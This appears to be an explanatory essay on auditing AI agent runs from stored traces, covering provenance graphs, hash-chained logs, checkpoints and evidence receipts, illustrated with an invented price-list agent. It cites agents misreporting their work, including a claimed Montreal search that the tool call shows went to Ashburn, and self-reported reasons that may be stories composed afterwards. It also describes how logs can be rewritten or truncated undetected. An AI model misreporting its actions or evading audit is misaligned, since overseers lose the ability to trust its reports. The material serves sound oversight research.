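# Auditing AI agents whose reasoning is mixed with tool use

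## What a trace of reasoning and tool use contains

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools, read the results and choose its next step. Agents now write and run code, browse the web, deal with customers and edit company records. When an agent gets something wrong, the person investigating usually was not watching and has to work from a *trace*, the stored sequence of reasoning text, tool calls and tool results from one run. Reasoning text is what the model writes for itself before it acts. A tool call is the model's structured request to run a tool, such as a web fetch, a script or a database query.

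Debugging and live monitoring, which are more familiar than auditing, also use traces. In debugging, a developer reads a trace to find out why a run failed and then fixes the system. In live monitoring, a person or a program watches a run as it happens and can block an action before it takes effect. In an after-the-fact audit, the auditor has to establish what happened and who is accountable from whatever records survive. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor cannot add a field that nobody captured at the time.

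### The agent loop

The software that drives the agent is called the *harness*, or sometimes the scaffold. According to *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the harness both carries out the model's tool calls and keeps the record of the run. The main evidence of what happened in a run therefore comes from software that took part in it.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other current agents work in much the same way:

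1. The harness assembles the *context*, meaning all the text the model receives for its next step. At the start this is a set of instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request.
2. The model generates reasoning text, followed by either a tool call or a closing message to the user.
3. If there is a tool call, the harness runs the tool.
4. The harness appends the call and its result to the context and queries the model again.
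5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." It emits a request, and other code carries it out. A run may repeat this cycle a few times or thousands of times.

In Codex, each new prompt normally contains the whole previous prompt with new items added at the end, so an auditor who has the last prompt also has the earlier ones. But once the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted block that carries the model's understanding of what came before. From then on, the context differs from the full history, and an outsider cannot read the encrypted block.

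### Where the interleaving came from

The practice of mixing written reasoning with actions goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. Earlier work had mostly prompted models either to reason in text without acting or to act without writing out any reasoning. Yao and colleagues started from a standard description of an agent. At step t it has a context

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

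where each o is an observation from the environment and each a is an action, and it picks the next action on the basis of cₜ. Their change was to enlarge the set of possible actions so that it included any piece of language. They called an action of this new sort a thought. A thought changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation. All it does is join the context, where it can influence later steps.

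ReAct got a model to mix reasoning with actions, without training it to do so, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. People had written these examples by typing their own thoughts alongside their actions. The gains were uneven. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages, the mixed method answered 27.4% correctly, against 25.7% for acting alone and 29.4% for reasoning alone. On ALFWorld, a text game, it beat methods trained by imitation and reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points. A later test, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), found that performance on tasks like ALFWorld came from the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, not from the interleaving. ReAct therefore deserves credit for the format, but its results are weaker evidence that the format is why agents succeed.

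Yao and colleagues also claimed that people could inspect the thoughts to understand the basis of the model's decisions. But when they hand-checked a sample of 50 runs that ended in a correct answer, they found invented reasoning or facts in 6% of them.

Current agents do not need worked examples to reason between tool calls. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* compares a model with and without this interleaved reasoning on a question about sales revenue, which requires a calculator call and then a database query. Without interleaving, the model reasons once at the start and writes no reasoning before the database query. With interleaving, it writes a new block of reasoning after each result. Anthropic's current models interleave automatically, so a trace will often have reasoning before each action, though the model can skip it on simple requests.

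### A constructed example: the price list

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to correct one supplier's prices in its product database, which stores a price per piece. The company's standing instructions include "Enter prices exactly as the supplier shows them." The agent fetches the supplier's web page, where a table lists a hinge at 4.20, a bracket at 18.00 and a bolt at 9.50. Below the table is a note that brackets and bolts come in boxes of ten and are priced per box.

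The agent then reasons in private and runs one Python script. The script sets the price of the hinge to 4.20, the bracket to 18.00 and the bolt to 9.50, sends one email to the sales team to announce the new prices, and prints "3 rows updated, 1 email sent". In its final message, the agent states that all three prices now match the supplier's list. The hinge price is correct, but the bracket should be 1.80 and the bolt 0.95. Both prices are ten times too high, and the sales team has begun to use them in quotes.

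### Four layers and their writers

The run leaves four layers of evidence, and different parties write them. The last layer is the *side effect*, a change that a tool call makes outside the model.

| Layer | In the price-list case | Who writes the record | What an auditor normally receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | The model's private working | The model generates it, and its provider decides what to release | A summary, or an empty field |
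| Tool call | The fetch request and the Python script | The model writes the request, and the harness logs it | The tool's name and arguments, here the script's source code |
| Tool result | The web page's text and the script's one printed line | The tool produces it, and the harness files it | The output as the harness stored it |
| Side effect | Three changed rows and one sent email | The database and the mail server, if their owners keep logs | Nothing, unless the auditor obtains those logs |

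The reasoning text is the layer an auditor would most like to have and the one most likely to be missing. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, for example, no setting returns the raw text. Public databases of AI incidents do not fill the gap. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that reporting to them is voluntary and that the reports usually omit the reasoning because it is considered sensitive.

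Tool calls are more reliable evidence than written reasoning, because a tool runs only when the model has asked for it, but logs can still omit calls or their details. Nian and colleagues give the example of a database call logged without its arguments or the data it returned, so an auditor knows little more than that a call was made. Dai and colleagues found another gap in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and requested a single call. The record it saved contained nothing false, but it omitted both the rejected reply and the rejection.

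The evidence a tool result provides depends largely on where the tool ran. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes tools that the customer's software runs from tools that can run on Anthropic's servers, including web fetch and code execution. When tools run on Anthropic's servers, the model may run several searches before the customer's software receives anything, and the customer reads an account of work it did not carry out. If the company in the example used a provider-run fetch but ran the script on its own machine, its evidence of the supplier's page contents would come from the provider, and its evidence of the script's output would come from its own harness.

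A tool result is also the model's only information about what its action did. The printed line in the example shows that three rows changed, but not that two of the new values are wrong. Real agents have the same problem when they run code and cannot see all the logs it produces, which Ezell and colleagues list as a possible cause of incidents.

An agent's side effects lie outside the trace. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The transcript may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Bolin similarly says that Codex's main product is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, not its closing message. Ezell and colleagues cite a harmful case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes to the system and left the machine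 unusable.

For this layer, an auditor needs records from whoever runs the affected system. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) suggests that both an agent's deployer and a tool's provider could keep logs. The deployer's logs would better show how the tool affects the agent's behavior, while the provider's would better show the impact of the tool itself. In the price-list case, the harness's log contains the script, and the database's log, if there is one, contains the old and new values of each row. The old values, which the script does not include, matter for repair.

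To track authorship, Dai and colleagues label each passage that a reader cites from a record as the agent's narration, tool output that the harness recorded, or material from a party outside the harness. Under this scheme, the agent's closing message is narration, "3 rows updated, 1 email sent" is tool output the harness recorded, and only the database and mail logs come from outside. Authorship is separate from integrity (whether anyone has changed an entry since it was written) and completeness (whether every relevant event has an entry).

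### Four questions with different answers

According to Nian and colleagues, an auditor has to settle what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence can be trusted. Compliance and responsibility depend on facts about the run, and it helps to split those facts into four questions: what the agent did, what information was in its context, what reasons it gave, and which information in its context changed its action.

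The easiest question to answer is what the agent did. It fetched one web page and ran one script, which wrote 18.00 and 9.50 into rows that needed 1.80 and 0.95. The script's source shows the intended writes, and the database confirms the actual ones. The agent's own description is a poor substitute for either. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe an error from their deployment in which an agent reported searching the Montreal region while its tool call specified Ashburn.

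The context is harder to recover. In the example, it held the company's standing instruction, the user's request, the price table and, provided the fetch tool returned the whole page, the line about boxes of ten. An auditor who opens the supplier's page a week later may not see what the model received, because the page may have changed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, observe that in benchmark tests the context is spread across the benchmark, the harness and the model provider, which makes it hard to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw. The context is also split in Codex, where the user's software supplies the instructions and the tool list, while OpenAI's server adds a system message and sets the order of all three.

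The stated reasons come from the closing message and whatever summary of the reasoning the provider released. Suppose the summary reads "Using the figures in the supplier's current price table." That is true but leaves out the boxes and the standing instruction. Vispute and Kadam warn that the reasons an agent gives for its actions may be a coherent story composed afterwards. Some of the text may not be meant as reasons at all, because several Anthropic models write short progress notes for the person watching, and in one display setting these look the same as summaries of reasoning.

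The example has at least two possible histories, which differ in which information changed the action. In one, the model took the numbers from the table and gave no weight to the line about boxes. In the other, the model noticed the line, weighed it against the instruction to enter prices exactly as shown, and followed the instruction. Both histories produce the same script, printed output, database rows and summary. Vispute and Kadam describe a real-world counterpart, a database-troubleshooting agent whose tool calls would be identical whether it checked a component because it planned to check every layer in turn or because it had spotted a code in the error message.

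If the model overlooked the boxes, the company needs to check units before any price goes into the database, but if the model followed the instruction, the company's own instruction caused the error. Nian and colleagues describe the general difficulty that a trace records what each step did but not what the step relied on.

The auditor can get evidence by rerunning the task with the standing instruction removed and everything else the same. Because a model's output varies between attempts, the auditor would need many runs with the instruction and many without. If the wrong prices mostly disappear when the instruction is removed, the instruction is the likely cause, at least for runs of this kind. If they appear about as often either way, the company should look for another cause.

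## Provenance models for agent runs

Before rerunning the price-list task with one input removed, an auditor needs to know which inputs could have led to the wrong prices. Computer scientists have built tools to answer this kind of question for decades, mostly for scientific computing, where one figure in a paper may depend on a long chain of programs. They call the record of which inputs, steps and actors produced a result its *provenance*.

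### The planned workflow and the record of what ran

*Provenance for Computational Tasks* (Freire, Koop and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes two forms of provenance. *Prospective provenance* is the script or workflow that someone intends to run. *Retrospective provenance* is the detailed log of what actually ran. In the paper's example, researchers turn a CT scan of a head into a histogram and a surface image. The workflow lists the processing modules and how the output of one feeds the next. The log records each module's inputs and outputs, the user who ran it, and its start and end times. If the scanner later turns out to be defective, the researchers can follow the dependencies forward from the scan file and discount every result that relied on it.

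This kind of log does not require a recipe, which matters because AI agents mostly lack one. The company's instructions and the user's request set a goal, and the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. In the price-list run, the only piece of a recipe is the Python script, which the model wrote halfway through. An auditor can compare the script with what the database did, but has no earlier plan to compare with the decision to write it.

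### The W3C PROV model

The standard vocabulary for such records comes from W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013). W3C is the consortium that sets standards for the web, and its model, usually called PROV, describes any provenance record as a graph with three types of node:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or a database row.
- An *activity* is something that happens over time and acts on entities, such as running a program.
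- An *agent* is whatever bears some responsibility for an activity. It can be a person, an organisation or running software, so the term is broader than "AI agent".

The four main relations link activities, entities and agents. An activity *used* an entity, and an entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity. One entity *wasDerivedFrom* another if it is a transformation or update of the other, or was constructed from it. An activity *wasAssociatedWith* an agent, and this relation can also name a plan that the agent meant to follow.

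Because an entity has fixed aspects, a thing that changes is represented as several entities. W3C's example is a car in Boston and the same car later in Cambridge. In the price-list case, the supplier's page as the agent fetched it and the same page a week later are separate entities, and so are the bracket's database row before the script ran and the same row afterward.

The table below shows the price-list run as a PROV graph. It leaves out the tool descriptions, which every model call also used. Every activity has a wasAssociatedWith relation to the AI agent, and the script is the plan for the script run.

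| Activity | Entities it used | Entities it generated |
|---|---|---|
| Model call 1 | Standing instructions, user's request | Fetch request |
| Page fetch | Fetch request, supplier's live page | Page text, with the price table and the note about boxes |
| Model call 2 | Standing instructions, user's request, fetch request, page text | Reasoning text, Python script |
| Script run | Python script | New hinge, bracket and bolt rows, email, printed line |
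| Model call 3 | Everything in the context so far, including the printed line | Closing message |

To find which inputs lie upstream of the wrong bracket row, the auditor starts at the row and follows the relations backwards. In PROV's notation, one path looks like this:

```
wasGeneratedBy(bracket_row_new, script_run)
used(script_run, script)
wasGeneratedBy(script, model_call_2)
used(model_call_2, page_text)
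wasGeneratedBy(page_text, page_fetch)
used(page_fetch, supplier_page)
```

The other paths from model call 2 lead to the standing instructions and the user's request. Together with the supplier's page, that makes three inputs from outside the run that are upstream of the wrong price. The auditor can rule out the email, the printed line and the closing message as causes because they are not upstream of the price.

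That is a useful reduction, but the same query on the hinge row returns the same three inputs, and the hinge price is correct. The graph shows where the bracket price came from, but not why it is wrong when the hinge price is right.

Queries in the other direction are more immediately useful because they find what needs repair. From the script run, the graph leads to the email and, if the sales team's software also keeps records, to every quote that used a wrong row. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) measured a similar benefit with MATRIX, a prototype that records which policies and facts each task depends on. In a small test that Salas wrote, following these dependencies after a policy change cut the number of repeated tasks from 18 to 3 over three runs, and the results were as up to date as after a full rerun.

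### PROV-AGENT and its 3D-printing workflow

PROV has no special terms for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, and each tool run or model call as an activity. The record of a model call links it to the prompt it used, the model's name, provider and settings, and the response it generated. Decisions are also entities, so later steps can use them and a query can trace that use.

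To capture all this, developers put a decorator, a one-line label that adds behaviour to a Python function, on each tool. Whenever the tool runs, an open-source system named Flowcept stores its inputs and outputs. Developers also put a wrapper around the model to store each prompt and response. When a tool relies on a model's response, Flowcept links the two activities. The same group's *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) includes a sample Flowcept record from a chemistry workflow, with fields for the numbers the task used, the bond energies it generated, the start and end times, and the machine name. This method captures activity only in code that developers have prepared, so a model call that bypasses the wrapper leaves no node in the graph.

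The evaluation used a metal 3D-printing workflow under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors at the printer collect data on each layer, a physics model on a supercomputer predicts the effects of different control settings, and another routine scores them. An agent then asks GPT-4o, running in the cloud, which setting to use for the next layer. Each decision feeds into the next, so one mistake could spread through the rest of the print.

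Souza and colleagues ran five example queries on a workflow that imitates this one, because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. The queries traced a decision back to the first sensor data, listed the options and the response behind the decision for layer 2, retrieved the prompt and response behind a surprising decision, followed a decision's influence on later layers, and traced faulty data in both directions. This shows that one graph can join records from a printer, a cloud service and a supercomputer, and that an investigator can ask it sensible questions. Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and report no figures on how often the graph was complete or its answers correct.

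They also hope such graphs will show which input data led an agent to a particular decision. The queries fall somewhat short of that, since they return only the material the decision came from (the prompt and the available scores) and the model's response, including anything it wrote about the decision. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, notes more generally that a record that task B followed task A does not explain why the system chose B over C. Alnasir recommends recording at least the model version, the input state, the decision rule or threshold, and the branch taken. That works for a classifier that rejects candidates scoring below 0.8, but a language model choosing what to do next has no such rule to record. Alnasir lists the provenance of decisions made through models as an open problem.

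### The Agent Execution Record

One response is to have the agent state its reasons in a fixed format as it works. Vispute and Kadam of Oracle propose an Agent Execution Record in which every step has three fields alongside its tool calls. *Intent* is why the agent chose the action, *observation* is what it concluded from the result, and *inference* is how that conclusion changes its strategy.

In their example, an agent investigates a database that users cannot reach. At step 2, the agent's intent is to find the failing node by checking each node's listener, the program that accepts connections. The tool reports no listener on node 3. The agent records the observation that the missing listener explains the connection failures, and the inference that the root cause is still unknown and it should investigate node 3. The record also includes each version of the agent's plan, with the step that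 led to the revision, and a final verdict that lists its supporting steps. The list does not include step 1, which had ruled out a naming problem.

Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody can reliably recover these fields later from saved state. They define the saved state at step k as

Sₖ = (Mₖ, Cₖ, Tₖ),

where M is the message history, C is the framework's internal values and T is the tool calls with their results. The reasoning provenance is

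Rₖ = (Iₖ, Oₖ, Nₖ, Pₖ),

for intent, observation, inference and the plan version in force. They assume that the investigator has every saved state and the full text of every model response, and they still see three obstacles. Two runs can have identical tool calls and different intents, as with the listener check. The tool's output, "Node3: TNS-12541 no listener", does not contain the agent's interpretation of it. And a model may or may not write out how a finding changes its strategy, in wording that varies with the model and the prompt. They do not claim that recovery is logically impossible. Their claim is that it will not yield fields consistent enough to compare across thousands of runs.

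This seems right as an argument about format, though a good language model reading the transcripts could probably smooth out much of the variation in wording. The point about intents is harder to answer, because no reader can extract a reason the agent never wrote. But it also counts against the new fields. If two intents fit the same tool calls, they also fit the same intent field, since the agent fills it in and may do so with a plausible story. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the reasoning fields are self-reported. In the price-list case, an observation field such as "Three prices found; brackets and bolts are per box of ten" would have been good evidence that the model had registered the note. If the field had included only the three prices, both histories would have remained possible.

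For the tool calls, the record does not have to rely on the agent. Vispute and Kadam add three interceptors that write separate logs, which the agent can read but cannot change:

- A proxy around each tool server that speaks the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, logs every request and response.
- A trap in the command shell logs every command before it runs.
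- A file watcher logs every file that appears, changes or disappears in the agent's working directories.

After the run, a separate script compares the agent's record with these logs. It looks for calls the agent left out, calls it made up, and mismatched tool names or inputs, and it produces a *fidelity score* between 0 and 1. Comparing the inputs catches errors like the misreported Montreal search.

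The price-list auditor would learn little from a high fidelity score, because the agent described its calls accurately and the score does not cover its reasons. The interceptors also record only what happens on the machine. If a Python script connected directly to a remote database, the shell log would show one command, and none of the logs would show the three changed rows.

The evidence for the system as a whole is thin so far. Vispute and Kadam describe a preliminary deployment and a plan for testing, but they have not published results from the tests. Under the plan, experts would rate the intent field on 50 sampled steps, and a check would show whether agents that report ruling out a naming problem actually tested for one.

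*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) goes further and requires a record before any lasting change. Each record has typed fields for a claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions that connect the two, possible objections, missing evidence and a verdict. Under this rule, the script could not write 18.00 to the price list until a record existed for the claim that a bracket costs 18.00, and an incomplete record would block the write. This would have prevented the error only if the writer of the record, which may itself be a language model, noticed that the unit was in doubt. Chang and Chang reply to this worry that typed fields at least give other programs and people something to check. They present the schema as their contribution and make no performance claim, and their main worked case, a flood rescue, is an illustration.

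### Inferring dependencies from ordinary logs

Most agent runs have neither decorators nor intent fields, so several groups have tried to reconstruct provenance from the logs that agents already produce.

Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, start from exact matches. If an earlier tool call returned a file name, web address or identifier, and a later call has the same string in its arguments, their system draws an edge between them. Formally, output eⱼ feeds call cᵢ if

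K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(cᵢ.args) ≠ ∅, with j < i,

where K(eⱼ) is the set of identifying strings in the output and refs(cᵢ.args) is the set of references in the later call. Looser overlaps, such as a shared value or column name, become candidates. A language model then proposes edits to the graph, and the system accepts only those that respect the order of events and the graph's format. An auditor can still tell exact matches, candidates and the model's edits apart, which is probably the design's best feature.

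Wu and colleagues demonstrated the system on a physics calculation and a gene-data analysis. In the physics case, the graph showed several separate constants feeding one intermediate quantity, which then fed two further calculations, a structure hard to see in a chronological log. To begin measuring accuracy, they annotated by hand 10 traces containing 234 true dependencies. They describe the early results as promising, and a full evaluation is under way.

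In the price-list case, this kind of matching would find 18.00 in both the page text and the script and propose a link between them. It would not link the note about boxes or the standing instruction to the script, because the script repeats neither. Matching detects only what the model copied, so it misses anything the model read, considered and set aside, and any instruction it followed without quoting.

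*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that organises the log around claims. The tool runs alongside an unmodified Codex session, copies the transcript and parses it into records by fixed rules. A second model then groups the records into units of work and draws edges such as *uses*, *produces*, *checked_by* and *supports*. A reviewer can start at a statement in the final message and click back to the command output or file behind it.

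Kim and colleagues tried the graph on two sessions. In one, an agent cleaned an air-quality dataset and reported daily pollution patterns. The graph showed that its first script had failed because a software package was missing, and linked the failure to the later repair and successful rerun. In the other, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library. After the first version passed its tests, the agent checked how similar functions handle missing nodes and added a safeguard. The graph shows these two stages separately, which the finished code does not, and shows which test covered which behaviour. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers find more errors with the graph, or whether the same session would yield the same graph twice. They treat it as an audit aid and keep the underlying records one click away, since the model that draws the edges can be wrong.

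This kind of review could work well for the price list. A reviewer can trace the claim that all three prices match the supplier's list back to the page text and see the note about boxes there. That would reveal the error, but not what caused the model to make it.

The links in such a graph can also be wrong because someone has swapped part of the evidence. A genuine citation and a genuine log may come from different runs, for example. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTIONS WITH RECEIPTS*, tie the pieces together with a receipt for each claim. The receipt identifies the claim's position in the answer, the exact passage it cites, the version of the source, and the ordered events that led to the answer. Each part has a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes, and a final hash covers them all:

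D = H(events ‖ claim ‖ position ‖ evidence ‖ run and source version).

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the parts end to end. A receipt no longer matches if it is moved to another claim or run.

Hu and colleagues made 1,280 attempts to substitute one piece of evidence for another, and the receipts exposed 1,275 of them. When the attack moved a claim, a citation plus a separate log caught only 18% of attempts. Adding a shared run number raised that to 23%, and the full receipt raised it to 99%. These results assume that the software records the run accurately, because a receipt can only preserve what that software wrote.

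A valid receipt also does not mean that the passage supports the claim. In another test, the checker rejected all 144 receipts whose structure Hu and colleagues had damaged, but it accepted all 16 claims they had worded to get past its simple test of support, which requires half of the claim's words to appear in the passage. For this reason, they judge a receipt's validity separately from whether the passage supports the claim. A stricter test of support did better on 384 new pairs of claims and passages, wrongly accepting about 7% of unsupported claims. A receipt linking "The bracket costs 18.00" to the supplier's table would pass every integrity check and the word test, even though the price it accurately quotes is ten times too high.

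### The whole-context limit

The definition of derivation is a recurring difficulty. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting activity used the paint and generated the picture, but the picture does not derive from that paint. A chain of *used* and *wasGeneratedBy* is therefore necessary for derivation but not sufficient. Some influence must also have occurred, and PROV leaves open how to establish it.

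A provenance graph shows which inputs could have influenced a step, but not which ones did. This is a minor problem in a conventional workflow. A module that computes a histogram, for example, takes one file and a few settings, and it is fair to assume that all of them mattered. A language model takes its entire context as input at every call, so the graph records every item in the context as used and places it upstream of the next action, whether or not it influenced the decision.

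A finer graph would not show whether the model overlooked the note about boxes or overruled it. The auditor could split the supplier's page into two entities, the price table and the note, but model call 2 used both. The *used* and *wasGeneratedBy* edges would therefore be the same in either case. Only the *wasDerivedFrom* edges could differ, and the trace does not determine those.

*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) labels each dependency between steps, an edge in its graph, by how it is known. An *observed* edge is based on an access visible in the trace, such as two steps touching the same file. A *declared* edge comes from extra logging. An *inferred* edge is based on a stated assumption, the weakest of which is "full history", where each step depends on every earlier one. Under that assumption, a run of n steps always has n(n − 1)/2 edges, so the graph shows only how long the run was.

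Observed edges are better, though Zhao warns that they establish shared access, not reliance. In one dataset, where agents work on a database, the traces did not show which earlier read a write had relied on, so Zhao had to connect each important write to all of them.

Zhao then tested whether the observed edges help predict which runs will fail, using six collections of tool-use, coding and web-browsing runs. Adding the edges to a simple model based on run size improved predictions in three of the six. Zhao also replaced the real edges with fake ones, so that each step depended on the same number of earlier steps but on different ones. The fake edges predicted failure about as well. On the database runs, the score was 0.665 with the real edges and 0.654 with the fake ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one set of coding runs, the fake edges scored slightly higher, 0.811 to 0.804.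 After correction for multiple tests, none of the six collections showed a reliable difference between real and fake edges.

This result is limited in two ways. Zhao summarised each graph in four numbers, two of which were necessarily the same in the counterfeits. Predicting failure across hundreds of runs also differs from explaining one wrong price. Still, Zhao had registered the prediction that the real edges would outperform the counterfeits before running the test, and they did not. Correlation with outcomes is therefore not enough to show that a plausible-looking dependency graph offers insight.

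The model can also declare which items governed its decision. MATRIX does this for company policies, separating the records a decision relied on from those a search only returned. In five scenarios, MATRIX and a conventional retrieval system chose the same actions but differed in whether they also cited documents that did not apply. However, a language model selects the policies, and Salas notes that if it picks the wrong one, the log will preserve the mistake. A related MATRIX rule, meant to stop decisions when required documents were missing, failed outside its original setting. On the first set of cases from a different author role, it blocked every complete case as well as every incomplete one.

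An auditor may not always need to know what influenced an agent's decision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates what influenced an outcome from what evidence supports it. A tool's output can sway a decision without justifying it. The note about boxes shows that 18.00 is wrong as a price per piece, whether or not the note ever affected the model. Claim graphs and receipts are meant to show support, which an auditor can often check by reading the sources. But to decide whether to rewrite its standing instruction, the company needs to know what influenced the model, and that takes other methods, such as rerunning the agent with one input changed. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests the whole chain of provenance.

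A provenance graph is good at ruling out influences. By W3C's definition, an entity cannot affect an activity before the activity begins to use it. Suppose the fetch tool had cut off the supplier's page after the price table. The note about boxes would never have reached the context, so the model could not have overlooked or overruled it, and the company should fix the fetch tool. A complete copy of what the model received is enough to check whether the note reached it.

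The limit also applies only to steps that pass through the model. If the script had read the bracket's price from the saved page, ordinary program analysis could have shown that the new row derived from that cell of the table. Instead, the model typed 18.00 into the script, which lost the exact link between the page and the row.

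## Formal arguments about what a log can prove

The price-list auditor can rule out the note about boxes only if the stored page text is what the model received and the log contains every fetch. The first condition is about the log's *integrity* (no entry has changed), and the second is about its *completeness* (no entry is missing). Zhao and colleagues point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) that financial auditors similarly test whether the recorded transactions took place and, separately, whether any are missing.

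Most proposals for protecting agent logs deal with integrity. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) lists completeness as a non-goal. Its recorder protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that every event will reach it.

### Edits, deletions and events nobody logged

The usual protection is a *hash chain*. It commonly uses SHA-256, a hash function that in practice never gives two different inputs the same hash. In a hash chain, each hash covers the current entry and the hash before it:

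hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry and h₀ is a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the word "GENESIS" for it. To verify the log, a program recomputes every hash from the start and reports the first mismatch.

Suppose the price-list log has three entries: the page fetch (e₁), the Python script (e₂) and the closing message (e₃).

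```
h1 = SHA-256("GENESIS" ‖ e1)
h2 = SHA-256(h1 ‖ e2)
h3 = SHA-256(h2 ‖ e3)
```

To hide the error, an employee changes 18.00 to 1.80 in e₂. The recomputed h₂ no longer equals the stored one, so the verifier reports the second entry. If the employee also replaces h₂, the mismatch moves to h₃, and if they replace h₃ too, the log is consistent again. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a design for agent harnesses, states as a theorem that the check detects an edit if the editor cannot recompute the rest of the chain. Anyone with write access to the whole log can recompute it, because SHA-256 uses no secret key.

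The remedy is a *checkpoint*, a copy of a recent hash that an outside party keeps. If that party has the original h₃, the rewritten log will not match it. A checkpoint also exposes the deletion of the newest entries, which the chain alone does not, because removing e₃ and h₃ from the price-list log leaves a valid log with two entries.

Checkpoints cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. Suppose the agent ran a second script before its closing message and the harness failed to record it. The harness would still compute h₃ from h₂ and e₃, so all three hashes would be the same as in a run without the second script.

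| What happened | Check of the log alone | Check against an outside copy of h₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited e₂ and left the hashes | Fails | Fails |
| Someone edited e₂ and recomputed h₂ and h₃ | Passes | Fails |
| Someone deleted e₃ and h₃ | Passes | Fails |
| The agent ran a second script that the harness never logged | Passes | Passes |

In *CATP*, Zhou (2026) tested whether a logging system for coding agents detects deleted entries. Zhou built a chain of 600 entries and kept an outside checkpoint at entry 400. After a cut to 550 entries, the log passed its own check and matched the checkpoint. After a cut to 350, it still passed its own check but did not match the checkpoint. Entries added after the latest checkpoint can therefore be deleted from the end of the log without detection.

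Who holds the checkpoint also matters. According to *Bounded Loops*, a hash in the operator's terminal is weak evidence, a copy in an append-only log is better, and a countersignature from a service that the run cannot reach is better still. *Bounded Loops* compares the log with a list of the steps the run was supposed to contain, to detect whether the end of the log is missing. This works for a planned workflow, but not for an agent that chooses each step as it goes, because there is no such list to compare against.

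Signing a log requires a secret key, so someone without the key cannot pass off an edited log as the original. The key's owner, which may be the company under audit, still can. A signature also proves only that the signer made a statement, which may be false. Zhou prepared receipts with valid signatures, each with one detail that contradicted its log entry. CATP's verifier at first accepted five of these, including one with the wrong tool and one with the wrong decision, because it did not compare those fields. Nian and colleagues also note that a signature added later proves nothing about changes made before it.

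### Five conditions for an audit

Integrity is one of five conditions in the framework that Nian and colleagues call Auditable Agents. They write an audit's result as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ),

and each part depends on one condition.

| Condition | Part of the result | How they measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | The action, s | Share of relevant actions in the log, and share of needed fields that survive |
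| Lifecycle coverage | Its context, c | Share of phases in the log, such as retries and approvals, and the amount of activity missing |
| Policy checkability | Comply or violate, ν | Share of policies that the log can decide, and the delay before it reveals a violation |
| Responsibility attribution | The chain of responsibility, r | Share of actions that an auditor can trace back to the person or component that started them |
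| Evidence integrity | The protection of the log, σ | A scale from none through append-only and hash-chained to signed, and the time verification takes |

For actions, they separate *covered* from *recoverable*. A log covers an action if it contains anything about it. An auditor can recover the action only if enough fields survive to reconstruct it. The two measures are

ACR = relevant actions with at least one field in the log ÷ all relevant actions

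RF = the average, over covered actions, of (needed fields in the log ÷ needed fields).

Suppose the price-list auditor needs four fields for each tool call: the tool's name, its arguments, its output and the time. If the harness logged only the names and times of both calls, ACR would be 2/2 = 1 and RF would be 2/4 = 0.5. The log would cover every call but omit the script that set the wrong prices.

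Someone who has only the log cannot calculate ACR, because its denominator counts the actions that took place, whether or not they were logged. Lifecycle coverage has the same problem. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that it does not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody logged, and they suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase.

Nian and colleagues' main formal result concerns policies that a program can check, such as "a person must approve this tool call". If a field that a policy requires is missing from every record that could bear on the policy, the policy is undecidable. For example, if a log format has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether anyone approved an email, however many emails it records. The proof is short because they define a policy as decidable only when the log supplies all its required fields. They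 say the result is not deep, but it is useful because a company can compare its log format with its policies before anything goes wrong.

But the result is too strong if read literally. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) had already presented a logic for incomplete logs, in which each basic fact is true, false or unknown. One rule in the paper lets a hospital send a patient's health information if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has consented. If the log records the patient's consent, the hospital complied, even if the purpose is unknown. A missing field therefore makes a policy undecidable only when the answer depends on that field.

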